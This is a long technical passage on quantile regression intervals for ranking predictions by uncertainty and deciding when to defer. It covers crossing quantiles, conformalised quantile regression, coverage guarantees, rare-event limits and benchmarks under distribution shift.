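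A 98% interval would reveal the danger, since A's would run from 0 to 20 mg. A system that must avoid rare but large errors should therefore use a high interval level. However, extreme quantiles are harder to estimate because fewer training outcomes lie beyond them. Of 1,000 outcomes, only about 10 lie above the 99% quantile, compared with about 50 above the 95% quantile.

The ranking also depends on the scale of measurement. Taking logarithms of all the outcomes turns each quantile into its logarithm, but it can reverse the order of the interval widths. An interval from 20 to 30 mm is wider than one from 2 to 4 mm, but it is narrower on a logarithmic scale because its upper end is only 1.5 times its lower end, compared with twice for the other interval. Width in millimetres is the better score if a 5 mm error is equally serious for all tumours, and logarithmic width is better if the percentage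 error matters.

### Comparison with a Gaussian model

The main alternative to quantile regression is a network that models the outcome as normally distributed and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each input. Its 90% interval is μ ± 1.645σ, which is always symmetric about μ.

Many outcomes, such as the length of a hospital stay, are skewed. Suppose stays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, and therefore a standard deviation of 10 days. Even with the correct mean and standard deviation, a 90% Gaussian interval runs from −6.4 to 26.4 days, while the true 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.5 and 30.0 days. If a hospital used the Gaussian interval to plan for long stays, 7.1% of stays would exceed the upper limit, rather than the intended 5%.

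The Gaussian model's ranking may still be good. If stays are exponentially distributed for every patient and only the mean varies, the Gaussian width and the quantile width are both proportional to the mean, so they rank patients identically. In the drug example, the Gaussian width does better than the quantile width, at 9.3 mg for patient A and 1.9 mg for patient B, because the standard deviation depends on how far away the rare outcomes are. This sensitivity also makes the Gaussian width vulnerable to bad data. Changing the 10 to 100 in the earlier list of five outcomes raises it from 10 to 128.

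Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz compared the two approaches on eight small standard data sets, using 95% intervals. They accepted only models whose intervals contained between 92.5% and 97.5% of the outcomes in validation data. Of the six methods tested, only simultaneous quantile regression and the Gaussian network met this condition on every data set. Quantile forests failed on two data sets.

The quantile network's intervals were narrower on average than the Gaussian network's on five data sets, equally wide on one and wider on two. The largest difference was on Boston house prices, where the average width was 0.36 for the quantile network and 0.55 for the Gaussian network, but the quantile intervals also contained slightly fewer test outcomes (92% against 94%). Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz call the Gaussian model a simple but strong baseline. The comparison did not test whether wider intervals went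 with larger errors, so it does not show which network's interval width is the better score for deferral.

### When quantiles cross

Quantile regression can estimate a lower quantile to be larger than a higher one, which is impossible for true quantiles. Suppose a linear model estimates the 5% quantile as 4 + 0.8x and the 95% quantile as 10 + 0.5x. At x = 10 the interval runs from 12 to 15. At x = 30 the 5% estimate is 28 and the 95% estimate is 25, so the width is −3. A system that defers only when the width exceeds a threshold would treat this invalid interval as its most certain prediction.

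Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish two causes of crossed quantiles. The first is estimation error, where the true quantiles are in order but a model fitted to limited data gets them slightly wrong. The second is a model of the wrong form, which can give crossed quantiles even with unlimited data. Straight lines, for example, cross somewhere unless they are parallel.

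Crossing is most common when a model estimates many closely spaced quantiles. In *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, Chang (2025) reports that in models of school test results with 100 quantiles, more than 80% of cases can have at least one crossing between neighbouring levels. The 5% and 95% quantiles are much further apart, so they should cross far less often. In Chang's data, crossing was most visible among students with high earlier scores, where the test's maximum mark squeezes the results together.

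### Sorting crossed quantiles

The simplest repair is to sort the estimates, which turns 28 and 25 into an interval from 25 to 28. Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that, when the estimates form a curve over all levels, the sorted curve is at least as close to the true one as the original. This holds for any sample size and any estimation method. If the true quantiles at x = 30 were 20 and 30, sorting would reduce the two errors from 8 and 5 to 5 and 2.

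Chang objects that sorted estimates no longer minimise the original pinball loss. This is true of each level separately, but sorting crossed estimates always lowers the total loss across levels. Swapping two crossed estimates lowers it by the difference between their levels times the gap between the estimates, whatever the outcome. In the example, the reduction is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

Chang's other, stronger objection is that sorting most of a model's predictions amounts to reconstructing them. Sorting also leaves the width wrong. The sorted interval is 3 wide when the true one is 10, so the prediction still looks far too certain. Chernozhukov and colleagues treat crossing beyond estimation error as an obvious sign of a badly specified model and recommend a more flexible one. A safety-critical system should therefore check for crossing before sorting and defer the inputs where crossing occurs.

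### Preventing crossing during training

Another approach fits all the quantiles together and constrains them to stay in order at every training input. With standard methods, the computation can grow with the cube of the number of cases times the number of quantiles. Chang's faster method fits 100 quantiles to data on 70,000 students in 5 to 10 minutes.

In Chang's simulation with 3,000 cases, the constrained estimates had an average error of 3.56 points, compared with 1.12 for separate estimates that were then sorted. Chang considers the extra error negligible given that the constraint produces valid quantiles, but sorting also puts the quantiles in order, so the constraint has no clear advantage here. Because the true quantiles in the simulation never cross, the constraint alone should not cause such a large error. The approximations in the fitting method may be responsible.

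Non-crossing constraints also affect interval width. *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (Szendrei, Bhattacharjee and Schaffer, 2024) shows that these constraints pull the coefficients for different quantiles towards one another. A single parameter controls the strength of the pull. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary quantile regression, and setting it to 1 gives the standard constrained version. In the limit, as the parameter grows, all the quantiles have the same slopes and differ only by a constant. The interval then has the same width for every input, so width cannot be used to rank inputs by uncertainty.

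A neural network can be structured so that its quantiles never cross. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026), which predicts survival times, calculates each quantile by adding a positive amount to the one below it. This amount comes from the softplus function, log(1 + eᵘ), which is positive for any number u. For example, if the lowest quantile is 12 months and the network's raw outputs for the next two gaps are 2 and 4, softplus gives gaps of 2.1 and 4.0 months, so the quantiles are 12, 14.1 and 18.1 months. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, use a similar design that predicts the average of the quantiles and the gaps between them. They warn against producing the gaps with the ReLU function, because it can make a gap exactly zero.

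These designs fix the quantile levels in advance and remove quantile crossing as a warning sign. Where an ordinary network's quantiles would cross, a network with positive gaps between quantiles may output a very narrow interval that looks like a confident prediction.

Simultaneous quantile regression has no fixed list of levels, so it needs a different solution to crossing. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz found that learning all the quantiles together greatly reduced crossing in one simulated example, but their method does not rule it out. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* uses a network whose output cannot fall as τ rises, which guarantees the right order but restricts the choice of network. Shen and colleagues describe a training penalty that applies whenever the output falls as τ rises, which discourages crossing but does not prevent it.

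The method in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) leaves the network unrestricted. It runs the network with many random values of τ and takes the quantiles of the outputs, which amounts to sorting them. Each prediction therefore requires many runs.

Quantile forests and Gaussian models do not produce crossing quantiles, because a forest takes all its quantiles from one sorted list of outcomes and a Gaussian model derives them from one bell curve. Meinshausen notes that growing separate trees for each quantile might make a forest slightly more accurate, but the quantiles could then cross.

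### Which hard cases width can reveal

When the model is correct and has enough data, interval width measures the spread of outcomes at a given input. This spread is data uncertainty, so intervals should be wider for ambiguous inputs. If patients with similar scans respond very differently to a treatment, the interval for such a scan should be wide, and adding more such patients to the training set should not make it narrow. The width does not show whether the outcomes fill the interval or cluster at its two ends. An interval may also be wide because the model is too simple to separate two groups of patients that a better model could tell apart.

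Gustafsson and colleagues point out that interval width does not measure model uncertainty in either quantile regression or Gaussian models. The pinball loss depends only on predictions for training inputs, so training does not require a model to give a wide interval for an input unlike any it was trained on. Meinshausen likewise notes that quantile forests can detect an unusual outcome for a given input but not an unusual input.

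Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz therefore use a separate score for unfamiliar inputs. They train a set of simple functions to output zero on the network's internal features for the training data, and treat outputs far from zero as a sign of an unfamiliar input. They tested the score only on image classifiers, where it detected images from unseen classes with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for entropy. They leave open how to combine the score with interval width, since the two have different units.

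Interval width also cannot identify some confident errors. Even perfect 90% intervals miss one outcome in ten, including some at inputs with narrow intervals. If 400 of 1,000 patients have narrow intervals with exactly 90% coverage, about 40 of them will have outcomes outside those intervals. A threshold on width cannot separate these 40 from the other 360 without other information about the patients.

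## Coverage of quantile intervals and its correction

A 90% interval fitted to limited data usually contains fewer than 90% of new outcomes. Conformalised quantile regression, a widely used correction, uses held-out data to bring average coverage back to 90%. However, it changes the width of every interval by the same amount, so it does not improve the ranking of inputs by uncertainty.

### Why fitted intervals cover too little

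Training places the 90% quantile so that about 90% of the training outcomes lie below it. The model partly fits chance variation in those outcomes. New outcomes vary differently, so usually fewer than 90% of them lie below the fitted quantile.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that this happens even when the model has the right form and there are more training cases than features. For a linear model with d features and n training cases, the share of new outcomes below the fitted τ quantile is approximately

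τ − (τ − ½) × d/n

for τ above ½. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise that is independent of them.
- The features are normally distributed.
- The noise has a smooth density but can otherwise have any distribution.
- Both d and n are large, and d/n is small.

With ten training cases per feature, the fitted 90% quantile covers about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 86% of new outcomes. The loss is larger for an interval because it happens at both ends. About 90.5% of outcomes lie below the fitted 95% quantile and, by symmetry, 9.5% lie below the fitted 5% quantile. The interval between them contains about 81% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%.

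The bias comes mainly from errors in the coefficients, which make the fitted quantile too high for some inputs and too low for others. These errors reduce average coverage because outcomes are denser just below the correct quantile than just above it. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 mm, so the correct 90% quantile is 1.28 mm above the mean. Where the estimate is 0.5 mm too high, 96% of outcomes lie below it, and where it is 0.5 mm too low, 78% do, which gives an average of 87%.

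Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, fitted a 90% quantile to 300 simulated cases with 90 features. The miss rate was more than twice the intended 10%, which agrees with the formula's 22%.

Neural networks can have much worse coverage. Bai and colleagues fitted 90% quantiles to real data with a linear model and with networks that had 64 or 512 units per layer. The table gives the percentage of test outcomes below the fitted quantile for four of their six data sets.

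| Data set | Features | Training cases | Linear | 64 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike hire | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 |
| School results | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| Medical spending | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 |
| Crime rates | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 |

When Bai and colleagues trained only the last layer of the wider network, coverage on the crime data rose from 63% to 88%. This suggests that coverage was low because too much of the network could adapt to the training data.

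Under-coverage of this size is avoidable. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) trained networks with dropout and early stopping. The networks' 90% intervals contained 88.5% of outcomes on average across eleven data sets. Quantile forests over-covered, at 92.6%.

Fitting a higher quantile could compensate for the bias. With ten cases per feature, the formula implies that a linear model fitted at the 94.4% quantile would cover 90% of outcomes. But the formula does not apply to neural networks, which need a correction based on their measured errors.

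### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano and colleagues measure those errors on held-out cases. From here on, n is the number of held-out cases and α is the share of outcomes that the intervals may miss. The method has five steps:

1. Split the labelled data at random into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train a model on the training part to estimate a lower quantile and an upper quantile.
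3. For each held-out case with true outcome y, calculate the score max(lower − y, y − upper).
4. Sort the scores and find the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it c.
5. For each new input, output the interval from lower − c to upper + c.

The size of the score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval. The score is positive when the outcome is outside the interval, negative when it is inside, and zero when it is at either end.

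Suppose a model estimates the 10% and 90% quantiles of tumour diameter, so α = 0.2, and there are nine held-out tumours.

| Tumour | Interval (mm) | True diameter (mm) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 14 | 12 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 to 11 | 10 | −1 |
| 3 | 15 to 22 | 18 | −3 |
| 4 | 12 to 16 | 17 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 to 30 | 26 | −4 |
| 6 | 9 to 12 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | 14 to 19 | 22 | 3 |
| 8 | 11 to 15 | 15 | 0 |
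| 9 | 18 to 26 | 31 | 5 |

The original intervals contain only five of the nine diameters. In order, the scores are −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the correction c is the eighth smallest score, 3 mm. A new tumour with an interval from 13 to 18 mm gets a corrected interval from 10 to 21 mm.

If the original intervals are too wide, c is negative and the correction shrinks them. In Romano and colleagues' experiments, the correction lowered the average coverage of the forests' intervals from 92.6% to 90.3% and their average length from 2.23 to 1.41, in units of the average size of the outcome. For neural networks, coverage rose from 88.5% to 90.1% and length fell from 1.49 to 1.40. Romano and colleagues also tuned the quantile levels of the corrected models, which probably explains part of the shortening.

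### The coverage guarantee

By the theorem, a corrected interval contains a new outcome with probability at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The theorem holds however inaccurate the quantile model is, and assumes only that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent cases from the same population meet this condition.

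The corrected interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new case's score is at most c. In the example, this happens exactly when the new score is among the eight smallest of the ten scores (the nine held-out scores and the new one). As Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for the new score. The interval therefore contains the new outcome with probability 8/10, the required 80%.

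This probability is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new cases. A hospital uses only one held-out set, so its actual coverage may be higher or lower. For scores without ties, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the distribution of this coverage as Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With nine held-out cases and α = 0.2, there is a 20% chance that the coverage is below 70%. With 1,000 held-out cases and α = 0.1, the coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

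*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) describes tolerance regions, which offer a stricter guarantee. They must reach a chosen coverage for at least a chosen share of held-out sets. In the nine-tumour example, using the largest score, 5 mm, as the correction would reduce the chance of coverage below 70% from 20% to 4%, but each interval would be 4 mm wider than with the standard correction.

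### Why the ranking stays the same

The corrected width is

(upper + c) − (lower − c) = (upper − lower) + 2c

The correction adds 2c to the width of every interval, so their order by width does not change. The rank correlation between width and error therefore stays the same, and a system that defers a fixed share of inputs by width still defers the same ones. In the example, every interval becomes 6 mm wider, so a threshold of 14 mm after the correction selects the same inputs as a threshold of 8 mm before it.

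For example, the original interval for tumour 6 was only 3 mm wide and missed the true diameter. The corrected interval, from 6 to 15 mm, contains the diameter but is still tied for the narrowest in the table. A system that defers cases with the widest intervals first would therefore defer this tumour among the last.

Romano and colleagues also describe a version with one correction for each end, which controls misses above and below the interval separately. For their neural networks, it raised the average length from 1.40 to 1.58. The two corrections still add the same total length to every interval, so the ranking of inputs by length is again unchanged.

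The correction does matter for some other deferral rules. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose interval includes 20 mm, the size at which treatment changes. It would not refer a patient with an original interval of 13 to 18 mm, but it would if the correction widened that interval to 10 to 21 mm. The correction also changes how many inputs exceed a fixed width threshold.

A large correction can make differences in interval width hard to see. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested conformalised quantile regression on models that rate images and text, using features that predicted human ratings poorly. The corrected intervals were all nearly as wide as the rating scale. Cutting such intervals off at the ends of the scale can then remove what remains of the ranking by width.

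Like sorting, the correction can also hide crossed quantiles, so a safety check for crossing has to come before it.

Plain conformal prediction cannot rank inputs by uncertainty. It starts from a single estimate, uses the absolute error as the score and adds a fixed margin c on each side, so every interval has width 2c. *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* (2025) notes that such intervals are too wide for easy inputs and too narrow for hard ones.

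Another version divides each error by a predicted error size s(x) before finding c. Its intervals have width 2c × s(x), so ranking inputs by width gives the same order as ranking them by s(x). *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) also attributes differences in width to the fitted quantiles or the fitted scale. Romano and colleagues warn that a scale learned from training errors may be poor, because an overfitted network makes almost no errors on its training data.

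A better ranking therefore requires a better model, or a correction that varies between inputs. Gibbs and colleagues propose corrections that refit the quantile model, one of which raises the quantile level until the model reaches the target coverage on cases left out one at a time. For linear models, this method takes about as long as a single fit and needs no separate held-out set, which is useful when data are scarce. With more than about one feature per ten cases, it also needs a penalty on large coefficients. Refitting can change the ranking of interval widths, but the method is designed to correct coverage, so any effect on deferral needs a separate test.

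### Average coverage and coverage for groups

The guarantee concerns only marginal coverage, so coverage can still be poor in some groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are under 25, and the intervals contain the true value for 60 of them and for 840 of the other 900. Coverage is 90% overall and 93% for the older patients, but only 60% for the younger ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a patient gains nothing from more accurate predictions for other people.

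*When Alpha Breaks* (2026) measured this kind of coverage gap in a model that ranks stocks. Standard conformal intervals covered 98.2% of outcomes in the third of stocks with the lowest predicted error, but 78.0% in the third with the highest. Scaling the intervals by predicted error brought coverage to between 89.6% and 90.4% in all three groups.

Deferral creates a similar problem because the inputs a system answers also form a group. If the system answers only the half of its inputs with the narrowest intervals, 90% coverage overall could mean 82% among the answered inputs and 98% among the deferred ones. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend grouping test cases by the size of their prediction sets and reporting the lowest coverage in any group. For intervals, this check shows whether narrow ones are more reliable than wide ones.

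The engineers can also get a guarantee for the answered inputs alone. They must choose the width threshold before they look at the held-out outcomes, then calculate c using only the held-out cases that the system would answer. These cases and a new answered case are exchangeable, so the same proof applies.

#### Limits on coverage for each input

Conditional coverage would require 90% coverage at every input. Barber and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Any method that did would have to produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input, except those with a positive probability of occurring exactly.

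The difficulty is that a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure measured to unlimited precision, almost never takes the same value twice. The data therefore contain no other patients with exactly the same input, and without assumptions, outcomes at that input could differ completely from those at nearby inputs. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

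A weaker aim is 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A simple way to achieve this is to use intervals with 99% average coverage. These miss the true value for at most 1% of all patients, which is no more than 10% of any such group, even if all the misses fall within it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can produce substantially shorter intervals on average, because the guarantee must hold for so many possible groups, including arbitrary collections of unrelated patients.

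#### Partial remedies

Guarantees are possible for a limited set of groups chosen in advance. Angelopoulos and Bates describe calculating a separate correction for each group from its held-out cases. Barber and colleagues analyse a version for groups of similar patients, such as all those within a certain distance of a given patient. The intervals must widen as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

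Separate corrections can also change the ranking of patients from different groups, though not the order within a group. Suppose c is 4 mm for patients under 25 and 1 mm for older patients. A younger patient's interval grows from 6 to 14 mm and an older patient's from 8 to 10 mm, so the younger patient now comes first for referral. This is an improvement if the original model understated the uncertainty for younger patients.

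This approach is less reliable for small groups. If a group has 50 test cases and its true coverage is 90%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a result of 82% could be due to chance. A correction based on so few cases is also imprecise.

A more accurate quantile model helps all groups, including ones nobody thought to check. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, note that the coverage of conformalised intervals at individual inputs depends on the accuracy of the original quantiles. The improvement comes without a guarantee, but it can also improve the ranking.

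### Very rare events

High coverage levels need a lot of held-out data. The correction is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of n scores, and this exists only if (n + 1)(1 − α) is at most n. Rearranging gives

n ≥ 1/α − 1

A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 held-out cases, a 99% interval needs 99, and a 99.9% interval needs 999. With too few cases, the method sets c to infinity. The nine tumours above are too few for a 95% interval, which would require the tenth smallest score when there are only nine.

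With the minimum number of held-out cases, c is the largest score, so a single unusual case or wrong label determines the width added to every interval. Pasche and colleagues warn that the correction can vary enormously between held-out sets when n is close to this minimum.

One proposal is to estimate c from the general shape of the largest scores. Extreme value theory shows that, under mild conditions, scores above a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale parameter and a shape parameter. Fitting this distribution allows extrapolation beyond the largest score in the data.

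The extrapolation is sensitive to the shape parameter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 held-out scores exceed 3 mm, the scale parameter is 1 mm, and the intervals may miss only one outcome in 10,000. The estimated correction is 11.6 mm if the shape parameter is 0.1 and 21.2 mm if it is 0.3. Fifty scores are too few to distinguish a shape parameter of 0.1 from one of 0.3 reliably.

Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for c. In their one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow, this gave better coverage than the standard method, whose intervals were either uninformative or too narrow. However, the guarantee no longer holds for every distribution, because it now requires the confidence interval to be accurate, and that depends on the tail approximation.

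### Predicting the paths of other cars

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, asked how much data a self-driving car would need to bound the movements of other cars. If the bounds fail once in 1,000 ten-second periods, a failure happens about every three hours of driving. Cheng and colleagues argue for a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per period, or one failure in about 32 years of continuous driving. They put the rate for human drivers below 10⁻⁷. The published uses of quantile regression they found had failure rates no lower than 0.05.

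One study used drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. A model was given the first two seconds of a car's path and the positions of the surrounding cars, and had to predict a region that would contain the path that followed. The quantile version used the smallest convex region containing the required share of similar training paths.

The task was easier than real driving. Every test case had close matches in the training data, and the model's inputs included the lane the car was heading for. A prediction also had to hold for only two seconds, because a self-driving car would then plan again.

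Quantile bounds were much more accurate than Gaussian ones at failure rates above 0.1, but their accuracy deteriorated quickly at lower rates. Each tenfold reduction in the lowest failure rate that the bounds could predict accurately required ten times as much training data. If this trend continued to a rate of 10⁻⁸, the bounds would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

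The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating the trend far beyond the failure rates tested. Cheng and colleagues support the trend with a theorem from learning theory, which shows that the number of examples needed also grows at least in proportion to 1/δ for a failure rate δ. They conclude that no other method would scale better, but the theorem assumes nothing about the distribution. Methods that assume a tail shape, such as extreme value extrapolation, can need less data if the assumption is right.

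A conformal correction needs much less data, but for α = 10⁻⁸ it still requires at least about 100 million held-out paths. At ten seconds each and 100 km/h, that is roughly 28 million kilometres of driving. The correction would guarantee coverage only on average and only for traffic like that in the recordings. With this minimum number of paths, the most extreme one would set the margin for every prediction, and that margin may be too wide for practical driving. In an example with Gaussian bounds at a failure rate of about 10⁻⁷, the region for one car already extended into the neighbouring lanes.

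A system can sometimes meet a strict target even when its individual parts do not. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 10,000 periods fail together once in 100 million periods. Cheng and colleagues accept this argument for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour, where different models are likely to be wrong about the same unexpected manoeuvre. They suggest combining learned predictions with explicit rules about how drivers must behave, such as not pretending to yield and then speeding up. The safety argument then depends on drivers following these rules.

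## Quantile intervals outside the training conditions

Conformal correction guarantees average coverage only when new cases resemble the held-out ones. When conditions change, intervals can miss most of the true values without becoming wider.

### Width where there are no data

The pinball loss depends only on predictions for training inputs. Two models that make the same predictions for those inputs have the same loss, even if one gives intervals 1 mm wide everywhere else and the other gives intervals 100 mm wide. The interval width away from the training data therefore depends on the type of model.

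A decision tree sends every input beyond its last split to the same leaf. A quantile forest trained on patients aged up to 70 therefore gives a 90-year-old the same interval as a 70-year-old with otherwise identical features. The interval does not shift or change width as age increases further.

In a ReLU network, each predicted quantile, like a classifier's logits, eventually follows a straight line as the input moves away from the training data. The interval's width then changes at a constant rate. Suppose the interval is 4 mm wide at the edge of the training range, and beyond that the lower quantile rises by 0.5 mm per unit and the upper by 0.4 mm. The width reaches zero after 40 units, beyond which the quantiles cross. If the upper quantile rose faster than the lower one, the interval would widen, but only because the model had continued a trend from its training data.

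*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) describes a neural model of how materials respond to strain. The model extrapolated well to strains somewhat above the training range, but at very large strains its intervals became narrower than the real variability.

Unusual inputs can get narrow intervals even when they come from the same population as the training data. In *CREDO*, Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026) divided the average interval width for outliers by the average for more typical inputs. With conformalised quantile regression, this ratio was below 1 on six of 12 datasets, including 0.83 for concrete strength. The conformal correction widens every interval equally, so it cannot reverse this ordering. Outcomes may vary less for some outliers, but the model also has the least evidence for these inputs.

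### A benchmark of engineering predictions

The most direct test of intervals under changed conditions comes from Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They compared 12 methods on seven datasets, using 95% intervals and five random seeds. They tuned every method only on data from the training conditions, as an engineer would have to before deployment.

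Each dataset had three grades of shift. Without shift, the training and test cases came from a random split. Under soft shift, the test cases were concentrated in conditions that were rare in training. Under hard shift, the training data contained few or no cases like the test cases:

| Quantity to predict | Training conditions | Hard-shift test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Cured for up to 28 days | Cured for longer |
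| Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power-plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht hull resistance | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Remaining life of jet engines | One type of fault | An additional type of fault |
| Carbon monoxide from a street sensor | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

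The first five hard shifts require extrapolation. In the last two, the inputs largely overlap with the training inputs, but their relation to the outcome has changed.

The next table gives average coverage over the seven datasets. The worst group is the part of the test data with the lowest coverage, and width is a share of the outcome's full range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
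|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Constant-width conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformalised Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
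| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees with normal errors | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 (answered cases) | 0.36 (answered cases) |

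Without shift, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval each averaged between 40% and 75% coverage. Their average coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent difference in interval quality among the 11 methods under hard shift, although seven datasets are too few to rule one out.

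Choosing settings using data from the training conditions did not help much either. Improvements on validation data correlated with improvements on test data without shift (rank correlation 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40), but not under hard shift (0.04).

Held-out data can also be misleading when conditions don't change. The jet-engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When Lawal and colleagues put measurements of the same engine in both the training and held-out sets, the coverage of constant-width conformal intervals on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. The held-out errors were smaller than those on new engines because the model had been trained on other measurements of the held-out engines.

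### Three ways the intervals failed

The first failure is that tree-based intervals stay fixed outside the training conditions. In an illustration with one random seed, the quantile forest and conformalised quantile regression with boosted trees both predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. The actual average was 25.4. Coverage on this dataset was 2% for the forest and 4% for the conformalised method. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed, every tree-based method had zero coverage. The conformal correction was far too small because it was calculated from speeds at which the model was accurate.

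Gaussian processes failed differently. They return to a default prediction far from the data, and their intervals widen with distance at a rate set by a formula called the kernel. With one kernel, the intervals for turbine wear covered every outcome but were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Switching to kernels chosen on the training data reduced coverage to 80%. For the conformalised version, the same switch reduced coverage on turbine wear from 100% to 54% but raised it on heating load from 25% to 72%.

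Under hard shift, the deep ensembles' intervals were too narrow, with only 60% coverage, but wider intervals still tended to have larger errors. The median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods. Deferring the cases with the widest intervals should therefore remove large errors more effectively with a deep ensemble than with quantile trees. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling the ensemble's intervals might restore coverage, but they did not test whether a scale learned before the shift would work after it.

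### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformalised quantile regression tries to adapt the correction to the new conditions. It gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new inputs. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = density of x in the new conditions / density of x in the training conditions

Lawal and colleagues estimated this ratio with a classifier trained to separate old inputs from new ones. Training it requires inputs from the new conditions, but not their outcomes. If the weights are correct and only the mix of inputs has changed, the coverage guarantee still holds.

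The correction is the smallest held-out score at which the accumulated weight reaches 95% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is unknown and therefore counts as infinite. If the new case has more than 5% of the total weight, the held-out weights cannot add up to 95%, so the interval is infinite and the system abstains.

Suppose there are 99 held-out cases, each with weight 1. A new case with weight 1 has 1% of the total weight and gets a finite interval. A new case with weight 10 has 10/109, or about 9%, so the system abstains. With 999 held-out cases, the same new case would have about 1% and would get a finite interval.

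Unequal weights also reduce the effective size of the held-out sample, which is (Σw)²/Σw², with both sums taken over the held-out cases. If 90 cases have weight 1 and ten have weight 10, the effective size is 190²/1,090, or about 33 instead of 100.

| Dataset | Abstains, soft shift | Coverage when answering, soft | Abstains, hard shift | Coverage when answering, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 26% | 0.95 | 97% | 0.67 |
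| Heating load | 54% | 0.94 | 100% | – |
| Power-plant output | 0% | 0.97 | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht resistance | 76% | 0.90 | 100% | – |
| Turbine wear | 0% | 0.94 | 100% | – |
| Engine life | 1% | 0.96 | 37% | 0.97 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0% | 0.97 | 68% | 0.95 |

The method abstained on 85% of hard-shift cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Under soft shift, it abstained often only on the datasets with small effective sample sizes. Errors in the estimated weights did not explain the abstentions, since using exact weights raised the rate slightly, from 26% to 28%, on the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate them.

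### An earlier test on images

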